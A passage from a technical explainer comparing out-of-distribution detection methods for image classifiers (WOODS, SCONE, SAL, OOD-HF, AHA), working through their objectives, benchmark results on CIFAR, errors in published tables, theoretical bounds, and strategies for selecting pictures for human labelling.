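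$$\psi(u) = \begin{cases} \lambda u + \tfrac{\beta}{2}u^2 & \text{if } \lambda + \beta u \ge 0 \\ -\lambda^2/(2\beta) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The slope of this term is λ + βu, or zero if that is negative, so the method is a weighted sum whose weights change during training. Suppose the ID loss is 0.08 against a limit of 0.05, with λ = 1 and β = 10. Then u = 0.03 and the current weight on ID refusals is 1.3. Training alternates between two kinds of update:

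1. For one pass of training, gradient descent updates the network with λ and β fixed.
2. The algorithm then adds a multiple of u to λ, so the weight goes up after a violation and down when there is room to spare. If the violation is larger than a set tolerance, it also multiplies β by 1.1 or 1.5.

A limit has no effect on the gradient when the network stays well within it. The tolerance was 0.05, so β grew only when the average ID loss went above 0.10.

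For two classes, Katz-Samuels and colleagues prove that the solution comes close to the best achievable detection on the kinds of OOD input in the pool, and that both limits nearly hold for new ID data. The remaining error shrinks as the samples grow, but its detection part carries a factor of 1/π, so the guarantee is much weaker when OOD inputs are rare. The proof assumes that training finds the exact solution, which is not guaranteed for a neural network. It also assumes a family of networks that is not too flexible, whereas deep networks can memorise random labels. Katz-Samuels and colleagues conjecture that having to classify well at the same time restricts the network enough, and that weight decay and a small learning rate also help.

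On CIFAR-100 with π = 0.1, WOODS had a mean FPR95 of 11.5% over five OOD sources, compared with 18.9% for outlier exposure and 19.7% for energy training, which both treated the same pool as outliers. The advantage of WOODS depends on how much ID data is in the pool. The next table gives FPR95 when the OOD examples in both the pool and the test set come from the same collection of random web pictures.

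| OOD share of the pool | Outlier exposure | Energy margins | WOODS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 75.3% | 66.9% | 62.5% |
| 20% | 65.4% | 56.1% | 49.9% |
| 50% | 53.7% | 48.1% | 45.0% |
| 100% | 44.3% | 43.4% | 45.6% |

WOODS loses its advantage when the pool contains only OOD images. Accurate human labels would produce such a pool, though probably a much smaller one. The table can't show how much of the improvement comes from purity, because a higher π also puts more OOD images in every training batch.

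Shah's apple-leaf experiment comes closer to testing what labels add. WOODS was trained on the same ImageNet-O pictures as the other methods, but in its case they were mixed into a pool of unlabelled leaf photographs. It had a lower AUROC on all three test sets than every method trained with labels showing which pictures were OOD.

WOODS also relied on some labels, because Katz-Samuels and colleagues chose its training settings using pictures they knew to be OOD. They also describe a way to choose settings without known OOD pictures, by picking the model that rejects the most wild pictures while accepting 95% of held-out ID pictures.

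### SCONE: a higher floor for ID pictures

Adding covariate-shifted pictures to the pool breaks the argument behind WOODS. The share of wild pictures accepted becomes

$$A_{\text{wild}} = (1-\pi_c-\pi_s)\,\text{TPR} + \pi_c\,A_{\text{covariate}} + \pi_s\,\text{FPR}$$

where A_covariate is the share of shifted pictures that the detector accepts. Neither limit covers this share, because the labelled data contains no shifted pictures. With 500 noisy pictures and 100 house numbers per thousand, refusing all the noisy pictures improves the objective five times as much as refusing all the house numbers.

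According to the published figures, the WOODS detector rejected 58.5% of an unlabelled pool of in-distribution images, noisy images and house numbers. House numbers can account for at most 10 of those percentage points, and in-distribution images for 2 to 4 if the detector stayed within its limit for rejecting them. The rest must be noisy images, so the detector rejected roughly nine in ten of those.

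It also misclassified many of them, and shifted accuracy fell to 52.8%. Lowering an energy score pulls each logit down in proportion to its softmax probability, so the leading class's logit falls the most. For the noisy dog, with logits (2.5, 2, 0.5), one step of size 1 gives about (1.93, 1.65, 0.42). The lead of "dog" over "cat" shrinks from 0.5 to 0.27, and smaller leads make errors more likely. Consistent with this explanation, shifted accuracy under WOODS fell as the share of noisy pictures in the pool rose, from 76.4% with none to 73.7% with 10% and 65.6% with 20%.

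SCONE changes one number in the WOODS problem. Labelled ID pictures must now have an energy score above a floor c_in, instead of merely above 0, while the detector's own threshold stays at 0. Bai and colleagues expected the higher floor to lift nearby shifted pictures as well, and so keep them on the accepted side. In their sign convention, the floor is a negative margin η. These are their results for different floors, with Gaussian noise as the shift and house numbers as semantic OOD:

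| Training | Shifted accuracy | ID accuracy | FPR95 | Wild pictures refused at threshold 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 75.1% | 94.8% | 35.6% | not reported |
| Floor 0 (WOODS) | 52.8% | 94.9% | 2.1% | 58.5% |
| Floor 2 | 58.5% | 95.0% | 3.2% | 55.5% |
| Floor 10 (SCONE's choice) | 84.7% | 94.7% | 10.9% | 17.3% |
| Floor 20 | 84.6% | 94.8% | 19.0% | 16.2% |

A floor of 10 raises shifted accuracy by 32 points over WOODS but only by about 10 over the ordinary classifier, because much of the gain recovers accuracy that WOODS had lost. Detection is worse than under WOODS but still far better than the ordinary classifier's. When the semantic OOD source was photographs of places, however, detection was only slightly better than the ordinary classifier's. SCONE's FPR95 was 37.6%, against 40.1% for the ordinary classifier's energy score.

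The last two columns also use different thresholds, because a floor of 10 may push the FPR95 threshold well above 0. A deployed detector with its threshold at 0 would reject fewer noisy pictures, but it could accept more than 10.9% of the house numbers.

Bai and colleagues prove a simplified version of their idea for two classes. Suppose every shifted picture lies within a distance δ of an ID picture of the same class in the network's feature space. Suppose also that the difference between the two logits changes by at most L per unit of distance, and that training meets both limits with no errors. Then the classifier accepts every shifted picture and classifies it correctly if

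$$c_{\text{in}} > \log 2 + \tfrac{1}{2}L\delta$$

The floor forces the logits of each ID picture so far apart that moving a distance δ cannot close the gap. With Lδ = 6, for example, a floor of 3.7 is enough. But raising the floor doesn't guarantee the condition, because a network can meet a higher floor by scaling up all its logits, which also raises L.

The same proof applies to any input near an ID picture, whatever its class. If a deer lies within δ of a horse, a classifier that meets the condition will accept the deer as ID. SCONE in effect relies on shifted pictures lying closer to the ID data than semantic OOD pictures do. Unlabelled data can't confirm this, and a clear photograph of a horse may well look more like a deer than like a badly degraded horse.

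Developers also have to choose the floor without labels. Bai and colleagues track the share of wild pictures that the detector rejects and stop where it drops sharply, which here happens between floors of 2 and 10. The drop shows that the detector has started accepting a large group of pictures, but those pictures may not belong to known classes.

### SAL: filter first, then train

SAL, short for Separate And Learn, picks likely outliers from the pool and then trains on them much as if a person had marked them ⊥. Du, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, return to a pool of ID and semantic OOD pictures only. The filter has four steps:

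1. Train a classifier on the labelled ID pictures and compute the average gradient of its loss.
2. For each wild picture, treat the predicted class as the correct one, compute the gradient, and subtract the ID average.
3. Find the single direction v along which these differences are largest over the whole pool. This is the top singular vector of the matrix of differences.
4. Score each picture by the squared length of its difference along v, and select those above a threshold that about 95% of labelled ID pictures fall below.

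A separate ID/OOD output then learns to distinguish the labelled ID pictures from the selected pictures. The training loss is an ordinary weighted sum with α = 10.

With CIFAR-100 as ID data and textures making up 10% of the pool, the filter wrongly selected 3.7% of the ID pictures and missed 30% of the textures. From a pool of 1,000, that means it selected 33 ID pictures and 70 textures, so about a third of the supposed outliers were ID. The trained detector still had an FPR95 of 5.7%, probably because the labelled ID pictures outweigh the similar ones that the filter wrongly selected. On CIFAR-10, using the filter's score directly as the OOD score gave a mean FPR95 of 16.9%, compared with 0.7% after training on the selected pictures.

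SAL's guarantee covers both the filter and the detector. With enough labelled and wild data, the detector's error comes close to the lowest achievable on the same kinds of OOD input, provided that the classifier can reach a very low loss on ID data and the pool's average gradient differs enough from the ID average. If ζ is a lower bound on that difference for every sufficiently good classifier, a sufficient condition is

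$$\zeta \ge 2.011\sqrt{8\beta_1 R^*_{\text{in}}} + 1.011\sqrt{\pi}$$

where R*_in is the lowest achievable classification loss and β₁ limits how fast the gradient can change as the weights change. The pool is a mixture, so its average gradient moves away from the ID average in proportion to π. Even with a classification loss of zero, the average gradients of OOD and ID pictures must therefore differ by about 1/√π, which is 3.2 when π is 10% and 10 when it is 1%.

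Du and colleagues checked the condition on CIFAR-100 and textures. At π = 0.5, they measured ζ as 2.49 and compared it with only the second term, 0.71. They dropped the first term because large networks can bring the loss close to zero. But that term also contains β₁, which they did not report. If the loss were 0.01 and β₁ were 10, the first term would be 1.80. The total would then be 2.51, which slightly exceeds ζ, so the condition would not hold.

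A more practical worry is that the filter might select covariate-shifted pictures as outliers. It scores a picture using its gradient, which depends partly on the gap between the softmax output and the predicted label. In the first toy example, the house number has a "dog" probability of 94%, a gap of 6 points, while the noisy dog's gap is 43 points. Other things being equal, the filter would give the noisy dog the higher score and might select it. SAL's experiments had no shifted pictures in the pool, so they don't show how often this would happen.

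On pools without shift, SAL detects better than WOODS. With CIFAR-100 as ID data, its mean FPR95 was 1.9%, compared with 7.8% for a WOODS variant with a separate detection output, though its ID accuracy was 1.5 points lower. OOD classes that resemble the ID classes remained difficult to detect. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and CIFAR-100 pictures in the pool, SAL accepted 24.5% of CIFAR-100 test pictures as ID at the 95% threshold, compared with 38.9% for WOODS.

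### A limit or a weight?

In WOODS and SCONE, the user sets a limit on ID refusals. This limit is much easier to interpret than the loss weight α in a weighted sum, which few users would know how to choose.

A weight doesn't guarantee any particular refusal rate. Suppose a separate output learns to tell labelled ID pictures from the whole wild pool, using the logistic loss given earlier. For a picture of a kind that only the ID source produces, the ideal output is

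$$q(x) = \frac{1}{1+\alpha(1-\pi)}$$

With π = 0.1, this is 0.53 at α = 1 and 0.36 at α = 2. If the detector accepts pictures that score above 0.5, doubling the weight makes it reject all of these ID pictures.

The user can easily fix this, though, by moving the threshold until the detector accepts 95% of held-out ID pictures. This works because changing α doesn't change the order in which the ideal output ranks pictures. FPR95 sets the threshold the same way, so published comparisons don't reflect how well WOODS controls ID refusals during training. The limit on classification loss may be more valuable, because moving a threshold can't repair damaged class predictions. But the limit is on cross-entropy, and doubling the starting loss could still reduce accuracy somewhat.

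Training with constraints still requires tuning. Katz-Samuels and colleagues tried two growth factors for β and three step sizes for λ for the constrained method, and three loss weights each for outlier exposure and energy training. The methods also used different detection losses, so the results don't isolate the effect of the constraint.

SAL's results suggest that a fixed weight can work well after good filtering. When Du and colleagues replaced SAL's filter score with GradNorm, which measures the size of a gradient without projecting it onto v, mean FPR95 on CIFAR-100 rose from 1.9% to 23.8%. That is worse than outlier exposure on the unfiltered pool. For SAL at least, detection depends heavily on which pictures the filter treats as OOD, and a human annotator could make that choice directly.

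## How do human-feedback methods train the classifier and the detector together?

SAL has to guess which wild pictures are OOD before it can train on them. Two closely related methods send a small part of the pool to a person instead and train on the answers. One is AHA. The other comes from *Out-of-Distribution Learning with Human Feedback*, where Bai and colleagues don't name their method. Their code repository is called ood-hf, so OOD-HF will do as a name. The two methods send different pictures for labelling, but once the labels are back, both minimise the same objective:

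$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim S_{\text{in}}\cup S_{\text{named}}}\left[-\log p_y(x)\right] + \alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim S_{\text{in}}}\left[\sigma(-g(x))\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\bot}\left[\sigma(g(x))\right]\right)$$

Here S_in is the labelled ID training set, S_named is the set of wild pictures that the annotator gave a class name, and σ is the logistic function. The first term is ordinary cross-entropy. The bracketed part is the detection loss, with the detector's threshold at 0. It uses the same smooth counts as WOODS to approximate the share of ID training pictures that the detector refuses plus the share of ⊥ pictures that it accepts.

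WOODS sets a limit on ID refusals, while this objective includes them in a weighted sum. Another difference is that this objective doesn't use the unlabelled pictures. The pool serves only to choose which pictures the annotator sees.

### Where each label goes

Suppose the detector currently outputs 2.0 for the clear dog in the toy example, −0.5 for the noisy dog and 1.0 for the house number. The clear dog appears twice in the table because it could come from the labelled training set or from the wild pool.

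| Picture | Label | Classification loss | Detection loss | Direct effect on g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear dog, training set | dog | 0.02 | σ(−2.0) = 0.12 | rises |
| Clear dog, wild pool | dog | 0.02 | none | none |
| Noisy dog, wild pool | dog | 0.56 | none | none |
| House number, wild pool | ⊥ | none | σ(1.0) = 0.73 | falls |

The house number affects only the detection loss. The noisy dog affects only the classification loss, where its cross-entropy term raises the "dog" logit and lowers the other two, which should improve accuracy on covariate-shifted pictures. Bai and colleagues' notation divides the labelled wild pictures into covariate-shifted and semantic OOD sets, with no set for ID pictures. An annotator's answer can't separate ID from covariate-shifted pictures, so the clear dog from the pool presumably goes in the covariate-shifted set with the noisy one.

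The noisy dog's row shows a gap in the objective. The detector refuses this picture because its score of −0.5 is below the threshold. The annotator's "dog" label shows that the refusal is wrong, but the detection loss doesn't use that label, because it compares only the original training set with the ⊥ pictures. A natural fix would be to add the wild pictures that annotators assigned to a class to the ID half of the detection loss, but neither paper tests this. Both papers plot the scores of noisy test pictures but give no refusal rate for them, so it is hard to tell how much the gap matters.

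### What the detector's output is computed from

In the formula, the detector g has its own parameters θ alongside the classifier's parameters w. The published descriptions of both methods do not specify g's input or which layers, if any, it shares with the classifier. The detector could be a separate network, an extra output on top of the classifier's layers (as in SAL), or the energy score of the class logits (as in WOODS).

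The detector probably shares some layers with the classifier. If they shared no parameters, α would rescale only the detector's gradients, and accuracy would vary with α only by chance. But when Bai and colleagues trained OOD-HF with six increasing values of α, shifted accuracy fell at every step, and the same happened with five values in their experiments on AHA. The drops are tiny, but if the order were random, a steady fall would occur once in 720 times for six values and once in 120 for five. Shared layers explain the results much better. The training details also support this, since they describe one model that starts from one pretrained CIFAR-10 network.

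The two remaining designs differ in whether a label for one task directly affects the other. If g is the energy score, the noisy dog's class label also makes acceptance slightly more likely. A cross-entropy step of size 1 on its logits (2.5, 2, 0.5) raises the energy score by about 0.18, because the gain in the large "dog" logit outweighs the losses in the smaller ones. The house number's ⊥ label would directly lower its "dog" logit. If g is a separate output, the two tasks influence each other only through shared layers. Anyone reproducing the results should first check the released code to see which design it uses.

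### How much one OOD label weighs

The detection loss takes separate averages over two sets of very different sizes. The labelled ID set holds 25,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. In one OOD-HF experiment with a budget of 100 labels, 43 pictures were labelled ⊥ and the other 57 were given class names. Each ID picture therefore has a weight of 1/25,000 in the detection loss and each ⊥ picture has a weight of 1/43, so one ⊥ picture counts as much as about 581 ID pictures.

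To see what this does, suppose that a certain kind of picture has density a among ID pictures and density b among ⊥ pictures. Its contribution to the detection loss is

$$a\,\sigma(-g) + b\,\sigma(g) = a + (b-a)\,\sigma(g)$$

The loss is lowest when g is as high as possible if a is larger than b, and as low as possible if b is larger. So the ideal detector accepts a picture exactly when it is more typical of the ID data than of the ⊥ pictures, however few ⊥ pictures there are. If the researchers had put all 25,043 pictures into one average, the ideal detector would accept any picture less than 581 times more typical of the ⊥ pictures than of the ID data, and a detector could score very well by accepting nearly everything.

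The same algebra also shows that this loss has no finite optimum, whereas the logarithmic loss used for the separate ID/OOD output described earlier is optimized by the probability that a picture is ID. Here, pushing each picture's score further toward one extreme or the other keeps lowering the loss. The loss doesn't determine how pictures on the same side of the threshold should rank, but FPR95 and AUROC depend on that ranking. In practice, training stops long before the extremes and the scores rank pictures usefully, but the ranking comes from the network and the training schedule more than from the loss.

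The loss also has a small gradient on pictures that the detector gets badly wrong. For a house number with g = 6, the gradient is only 0.0025, compared with almost 1 under the logarithmic loss. This limits the damage from a mistaken ⊥ label, but it also slows correction when the detector accepts a house number with a high score.

Whether training really applies the factor of 581 depends on how the code builds its batches. The published settings give a batch size of 128 and nothing about its composition. Three arrangements are plausible, and they lead to very different weights:

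| How each batch is built | Weight of one ⊥ picture, in ID pictures |
|---|---|
| Separate draws from the ID and ⊥ sets, separate averages | 581 |
| One shuffled list of all pictures, separate averages | about 115 |
| One shuffled list, a single average | 1 |

In the second arrangement, about four in five batches contain no ⊥ picture. When a batch does contain one, that picture usually makes up the whole ⊥ average, while each ID picture shares its average with more than a hundred others. The third arrangement would depart from the published formula, whereas the first follows it exactly but repeats the ⊥ pictures far more often than the ID ones. With 128 draws from each set per step, every ⊥ picture would appear about 58,000 times over the 100 passes of training, compared with 100 times for an ID picture. A network could memorise 43 pictures long before that. It evidently learned something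 more general, because its FPR95 on new texture photographs was 22.2%, compared with 52.8% for the ordinary classifier's energy score.

It is also unclear how the loss weights the class names. If the cross-entropy is a plain average over all named pictures, the 57 wild ones make up 0.2% of it. With α = 10, a ⊥ label would then have a coefficient almost 6,000 times that of a class name. Yet shifted accuracy in this experiment was 86.6%, up from 75.1% for the ordinary classifier. Such a large gain suggests that the code may well give the wild pictures extra weight here too. The formal version of OOD-HF's theorem allows separate weights for the two groups but doesn't give their values.

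The main experiments use 1,000 labels, but the number of ⊥ answers among them isn't published. If the proportion stayed at 43%, 430 of them would be ⊥, and the factor in the formula would fall to 58.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Both methods use a 40-layer Wide ResNet, a standard image network. The network starts from the pretrained classifier and trains for 100 passes with α = 10 and an initial learning rate of 0.1 that falls along a cosine curve. The listed momentum is 0.09, perhaps a misprint for the usual 0.9. The wild pool is the benchmark mixture described earlier, with Gaussian noise as the covariate shift. All labels come from a single round, and each result for OOD-HF and AHA is the mean of three runs.

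SCONE is the natural comparison because it was designed for the same mixture but uses no labels from the pool. The next table shows shifted accuracy and FPR95, in percent, for five sources of semantic OOD images. LSUN and Places365 are collections of scene photographs, and LSUN appears both cropped (C) and resized (R).

| Semantic OOD source | Shifted accuracy: SCONE | OOD-HF | AHA | FPR95: SCONE | OOD-HF | AHA |
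|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 84.7 | 88.3 | 89.0 | 10.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| LSUN-C | 84.6 | 90.6 | 90.7 | 10.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Textures | 85.6 | 90.3 | 90.5 | 37.2 | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| Places365 | 85.2 | 89.2 | 88.9 | 37.6 | 15.7 | 11.9 |
| LSUN-R | 80.3 | 91.1 | 90.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Mean | 84.1 | 89.9 | 90.0 | 19.3 | 4.2 | 3.5 |

Human labels improve shifted accuracy by about 6 points and FPR95 by about 15 points on average, with gains in both on every source. ID accuracy stays close to SCONE's. The two human-feedback methods are nearly tied, and AHA's only sizeable lead is on Places365, the hardest source for both methods.

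Most of the gain comes from having labels at all. On Textures, 1,000 labels for randomly chosen pictures already gave a shifted accuracy of 89.2% and an FPR95 of 9.5%. While checking their theorem, Bai and colleagues also trained a network on 50,000 labelled noisy pictures. Its 92.8% accuracy on noisy test pictures is a useful upper reference for classification. The ordinary classifier gets 75.1%, so OOD-HF closes about 86% of the gap with 1,000 labels. SCONE closes about 59% of it without any labels.

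SCONE is a weaker baseline for detection. On LSUN-C, its FPR95 is 10.2%, worse than the 8.3% from the ordinary classifier's energy score, which uses no wild data. On Textures, the Mahalanobis score, which measures how far a picture's features lie from those of the known classes, reaches 15.0% with the ordinary classifier. The human labels improve on that by about 10 points, compared with 32 points over SCONE. However, the Mahalanobis score does much worse on the three scene sources, with 68.6% on Places365, and a developer wouldn't know in advance which source to expect.

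Gaussian noise is also a favourable shift for the human-feedback methods. Bai and colleagues repeated the AHA experiment with 19 kinds of corruption, using house numbers as the semantic OOD source and training and testing on the same corruption each time. Mean shifted accuracy was 92.1% for AHA and 90.3% for SCONE. AHA's biggest gain was on frosted-glass blur, where it scored 80.5% against SCONE's 69.3%. On six mild corruptions, including brightness, fog and contrast, SCONE was very slightly ahead, and both methods were above 90%. Class names for shifted pictures seem to help mainly on corruptions that the ordinary classifier handles poorly. AHA's advantage in detection was steadier across corruptions, with a mean FPR95 of 0.07% against SCONE's 7.6%.

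### Errors in the published tables

The AHA paper reports SCONE's FPR95 on house numbers as 10.86% in its summary table and corruption experiments, but as 0.08% in its main results table. The higher value agrees with the results in the OOD-HF and SCONE papers. The lower value is almost certainly a copying error, because both it and the AUROC of 99.99% beside it are identical to AHA's own results in the row below. A reader who relied on the main table would conclude that human labels do not improve detection of house numbers.

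Some smaller slips affect the comparison less:

- The AHA summary gives SCONE's mean shifted accuracy as 84.95% and AHA's gain as 5.05 points. The five values average 84.07%, so the true gain is 5.93 points.
- AHA's shifted accuracy with LSUN-R is 90.86% in the summary and 91.08% in the appendix. The appendix row matches OOD-HF's in every digit, including the standard errors, which is why the table above uses the summary.
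- The captions for Places365 and LSUN-R in both papers give a pool with 50% semantic OOD and 10% covariate-shifted pictures, the reverse of the main mixture. This is probably a slip, but if it is accurate, those two sources had five times as many OOD pictures to find.

None of this changes the overall findings for OOD-HF, which Bai and colleagues had already reported with the same values in the 2024 preprint. The reported standard errors also warrant some caution. With LSUN-C, OOD-HF's ID accuracy has a standard error of 0.01 points, so the three networks differed by about two pictures in 10,000. Independently trained networks usually vary more than that. The runs may have shared their starting weights and labelled pictures. If so, the error bars leave out most of the variation a developer starting afresh would see.

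### What changing α does

Both papers include a test of the loss weight, with textures as the semantic OOD source and 1,000 labels. All figures are percentages.

| α | OOD-HF: shifted accuracy | ID accuracy | FPR95 | AHA: shifted accuracy | ID accuracy | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.76 | 94.49 | 5.29 | 90.01 | 94.53 | 3.25 |
| 3 | 90.61 | 94.43 | 5.35 | 89.80 | 94.51 | 3.19 |
| 5 | 90.52 | 94.41 | 5.29 | 89.73 | 94.53 | 3.19 |
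| 7 | 90.51 | 94.35 | 5.41 | 89.66 | 94.55 | 3.25 |
| 9 | 90.41 | 94.33 | 5.11 | 89.59 | 94.51 | 3.19 |
| 10 | 90.31 | 94.33 | 4.91 | not reported | not reported | not reported |

Raising α tenfold has little effect on either method. For OOD-HF, it lowers shifted accuracy by 0.45 points and ID accuracy by 0.16 points, but it also lowers FPR95 by 0.38 points. For AHA, shifted accuracy falls by a similar amount and detection doesn't measurably improve. On these figures, α = 1 looks at least as good a default as 10, which both methods use.

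The flatness probably comes from the detection loss, which can never exceed 2 and whose gradient nearly vanishes once every training picture is well on the correct side of the threshold. In OOD-HF's plots, the trained scores range from about −15 to 15, and at a score of 10 the gradient is already below 0.0001. A network that can fit a few hundred ⊥ pictures at α = 1 therefore has very little left to learn from them at α = 10, so the flatness does not show that detection and accuracy hardly conflict.

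A trade-off curve would need values of α well below 1, where detection starts to get worse, and values far enough above 10 that classification clearly gets worse. In the experiments with a uniform target on CIFAR-100, most of the change came between 0.1 and 1, a range that both of these tests leave out. OOD-HF's best FPR95 is also at the edge of the tested range, so a value outside it may do better. With one OOD source, one kind of noise and no error bars in these tables, a difference of 0.4 points in FPR95 could easily be chance.

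In the AHA test, FPR95 stays at about 3.2% throughout, while the main AHA result on textures at α = 10 is 5.6%. The caption describes the standard mixture and a selection rule that is not AHA's. But Bai and colleagues also report an AHA run on a pool with 30% textures instead of 10%, with an FPR95 of 3.19% and a shifted accuracy of 89.46%, which would fit as the test's missing row for α = 10. Despite the caption, the test probably used the richer pool and AHA's own selection rule. If so, its numbers aren't comparable row by row with OOD-HF's.

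### A theorem about the classifier only

OOD-HF comes with a theoretical guarantee, which AHA lacks. Theorem 1 concerns the classifier's expected loss on covariate-shifted pictures, R_cov. It doesn't cover ID accuracy, and neither the detector g nor the loss weight α appears in it. In the informal version, if training reaches the minimum of the classification loss, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

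$$R_{\text{cov}}(\hat f) \le R_{\text{cov}}(f^*) + 2\sup_w D_w + 4\sqrt{\frac{2V\log(2m)+\log(2/\delta)}{m}} + 2\gamma + 2\zeta$$

$$\zeta = \sqrt{\left(\frac1n+\frac1m\right)\frac{V\log(2n+2m)-\log\delta}{2}} + M$$

The trained classifier is f̂, and f* is the best classifier for shifted pictures that the network could represent. There are n labelled ID pictures and m labelled shifted ones. D_w is the distance between the average loss gradients of the two groups for a network with weights w, using the network's own predictions as labels. V is the VC dimension, the largest number of pictures that networks of this kind can sort into two classes in every possible way. γ is the lowest achievable ID loss, and M is an upper limit on the loss for any single picture.

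The bound guarantees nothing, because it holds for every classifier, including one that guesses. By definition, the loss on any picture is at most M, so the left side can't exceed M, while the right side includes 2ζ, which is at least 2M. The idea behind the bound is still sensible. A classifier trained mostly on ID pictures should do well on shifted ones if training on either group moves its weights in similar directions and the annotator has labeled enough shifted pictures.

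The full version multiplies M by the weight of the ID pictures in the classification loss, so it could avoid this problem if that weight were below one half. But with a plain average over 25,000 ID pictures and at most 1,000 wild ones, the weight is at least 0.96. The sampling term is far too large in any case. With 1,000 shifted pictures, it is about 16 even for a VC dimension of 1,000, which is far too low for a deep network. The best loss on noisy pictures that Bai and colleagues measured was 0.24.

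They also checked whether the gradient distance tracks accuracy in practice, using three kinds of corruption:

| Corruption | Gradient distance | Shifted accuracy, theorem check | Shifted accuracy, corruption experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 0.00030 | 82.0% | 92.0% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.00035 | 90.4% | 90.3% |
| Frosted-glass blur | 0.00040 | 92.4% | 82.2% |

Bai and colleagues correctly describe this as a correlation, but accuracy in the theorem check rises with the distance, whereas the theorem suggests it should fall. Someone probably swapped the accuracies for shot noise and glass blur, judging by the last column, which comes from another table in the same paper. Undoing the swap gives the order the theorem suggests. Three points are still very weak evidence, particularly as the bound uses the largest distance over all possible weights and the check presumably measured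 the distance for one trained network.

The theorem also does not support the way OOD-HF chooses pictures. The method's score, borrowed from SAL, favours wild pictures whose gradients differ strongly from the ID average, and choosing those tends to increase D_w, which loosens the bound. Bai and colleagues nonetheless found that the highest-scoring pictures gave the best results. They attribute this to the value of hard examples, which is plausible, but the theorem does not account for it.

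## Which examples should people be asked to label?

Developers can choose which wild pictures to send for labelling, but they can't control the labels they get back. Each class name goes to the classification loss and each ⊥ to the detection loss, so the choice of pictures largely determines how many labels each loss gets. A hundred random pictures from the benchmark mixture would yield about 90 class names and 10 ⊥ labels. If only 1% of the pool were semantic OOD, there would be a 37% chance that none of the hundred would be labelled ⊥, leaving the detection loss with no OOD examples.

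OOD-HF and AHA both rank a stored pool of examples by a score and then label one part of the ranking, which isn't possible with a live stream. In their experiments below, the semantic OOD images are photographs of textures.

### The gradient score

For OOD-HF, Bai and colleagues rank pictures with SAL's filter score, which measures how unusual a picture's pull on the trained classifier would be if the predicted class ŷ were correct. Subtracting the average ID gradient ∇̄ from each wild picture's gradient gives the columns of a matrix. With v as the top singular vector of that matrix, the score τ is the squared projection onto v:

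$$v = \arg\max_{\|u\|=1}\sum_{x\in\text{wild}} \langle u,\ \nabla\ell(x,\hat y)-\bar\nabla\rangle^2, \qquad \tau(x) = \langle \nabla\ell(x,\hat y)-\bar\nabla,\ v\rangle^2$$

To illustrate this with the toy pictures, we take gradients with respect to the three logits only, for simplicity, and set ∇̄ to zero, which is roughly right for a well-trained classifier. Each gradient is then the softmax output with 1 subtracted from the predicted class's entry.

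| Picture | Gradient (dog, cat, horse) | Score τ |
|---|---|---|
| Clear dog | −0.02, 0.02, 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Noisy dog | −0.43, 0.35, 0.08 | 0.31 |
| House number | −0.06, 0.05, 0.02 | 0.006 |

The noisy dog has by far the longest gradient, so v points in almost exactly the same direction, about (−0.77, 0.63, 0.14). A picture's score therefore depends on what else is in the pool. The house number scores low because the classifier is confident about it.

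In a real network, the gradient also depends on the picture's features, so a texture with unusual features can score high even when the network makes a confident prediction. According to a footnote in the journal version by Bai and colleagues, each gradient has as many entries as the network's last feature layer, which keeps the matrix manageable.

### The top of the ranking or the boundary

Bai and colleagues compare three ways to use the ranking. *Top-k* selection takes the k highest scores. *Near-boundary* selection finds the score that 95% of labelled ID pictures fall below and takes the k wild pictures closest to it. *Mixed* selection takes some of each. With 100 labels from the benchmark mixture, they got these results:

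| Selection | ID / shifted / semantic OOD | Shifted accuracy | ID accuracy | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 0 / 57 / 43 | 86.6% | 95.0% | 22.2% | 91.3% |
| Near-boundary | 44 / 50 / 6 | 85.1% | 95.2% | 41.7% | 76.6% |
| Mixed | 25 / 51 / 24 | 85.4% | 95.1% | 36.2% | 85.4% |

Top-k selection found more than four times as many textures as expected from random selection, while near-boundary selection found fewer than expected. The detector trained with near-boundary selection had only six ⊥ pictures to learn from. Its AUROC was lower than the 85.2% that the ordinary classifier's energy score reaches without any wild labels, but its FPR95 was still about 11 points better.

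The classification result is less obvious. Top-k selection had higher shifted accuracy than near-boundary selection, even though it supplied only 57 class names, compared with 94. This fits Bai and colleagues' view that hard examples are more useful, but the gap is only 1.5 points and they report no error bars for this comparison.

The top-k row also supports the concern that SAL's filter might select shifted pictures, since 57 of the 100 pictures with the highest filter scores were noisy CIFAR-10 pictures. SAL would have trained its detector to refuse all 57, whereas an annotator gives them class names.

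### AHA's search for the crossover

AHA looks for the part of the ranking where known-class pictures and semantic OOD pictures are about equally common. Let s(x) be an OOD score with its sign reversed, so that higher means more OOD-like. Bai and colleagues define the *maximum ambiguity threshold* μ* as the value of μ that maximises

$$F(\mu) = (1-\pi_c-\pi_s)\Pr_{\text{in}}[s\le\mu] + \pi_c\Pr_{\text{covariate}}[s\le\mu] - \pi_s\Pr_{\text{semantic}}[s\le\mu]$$

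F(μ) is the share of the pool that is known-class pictures at or below μ, minus the share that is semantic OOD pictures at or below μ. A detector that accepted every picture up to μ would have a total error of (1 − π_s) − F(μ) on the pool, so μ* is also the threshold with the fewest mistakes.

Bai and colleagues write that labelling around μ* corrects at least half of the detector's decisions. If the detector uses μ* as its threshold, however, labelling corrects at most half. Known-class pictures make up at least half of any stretch ending at μ*, because otherwise F would be higher at the start of the stretch. By the same argument, OOD pictures make up at least half of any stretch starting at μ*. The detector is therefore already right about at least half of the pictures on each side.

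Finding μ* requires labels because nobody knows in advance which pictures are OOD. AHA uses half its labeling budget on a *noisy binary search*. Unlike in an ordinary binary search, a single answer can be misleading, because some OOD pictures look familiar and some known-class pictures look strange.

For example, a pool might contain 16 pictures, ranked from least to most OOD-like, with a budget of eight labels. The six OOD pictures are at ranks 7, 10, 11, 13, 14 and 16. F is highest at rank 9, where the pictures up to that rank include eight from known classes and one OOD. The search has to find this rank from the labels. At each step, it draws a random picture from the ranks still under consideration and gets its label. It then updates a count at each rank, which is the number of class names minus the number of ⊥ marks among the labels up to that rank. It compares windows half the size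 of the current range by the lower of the counts at their two ends, and keeps the window where this is highest. In this example, ties go to the window nearest the middle of the pool.

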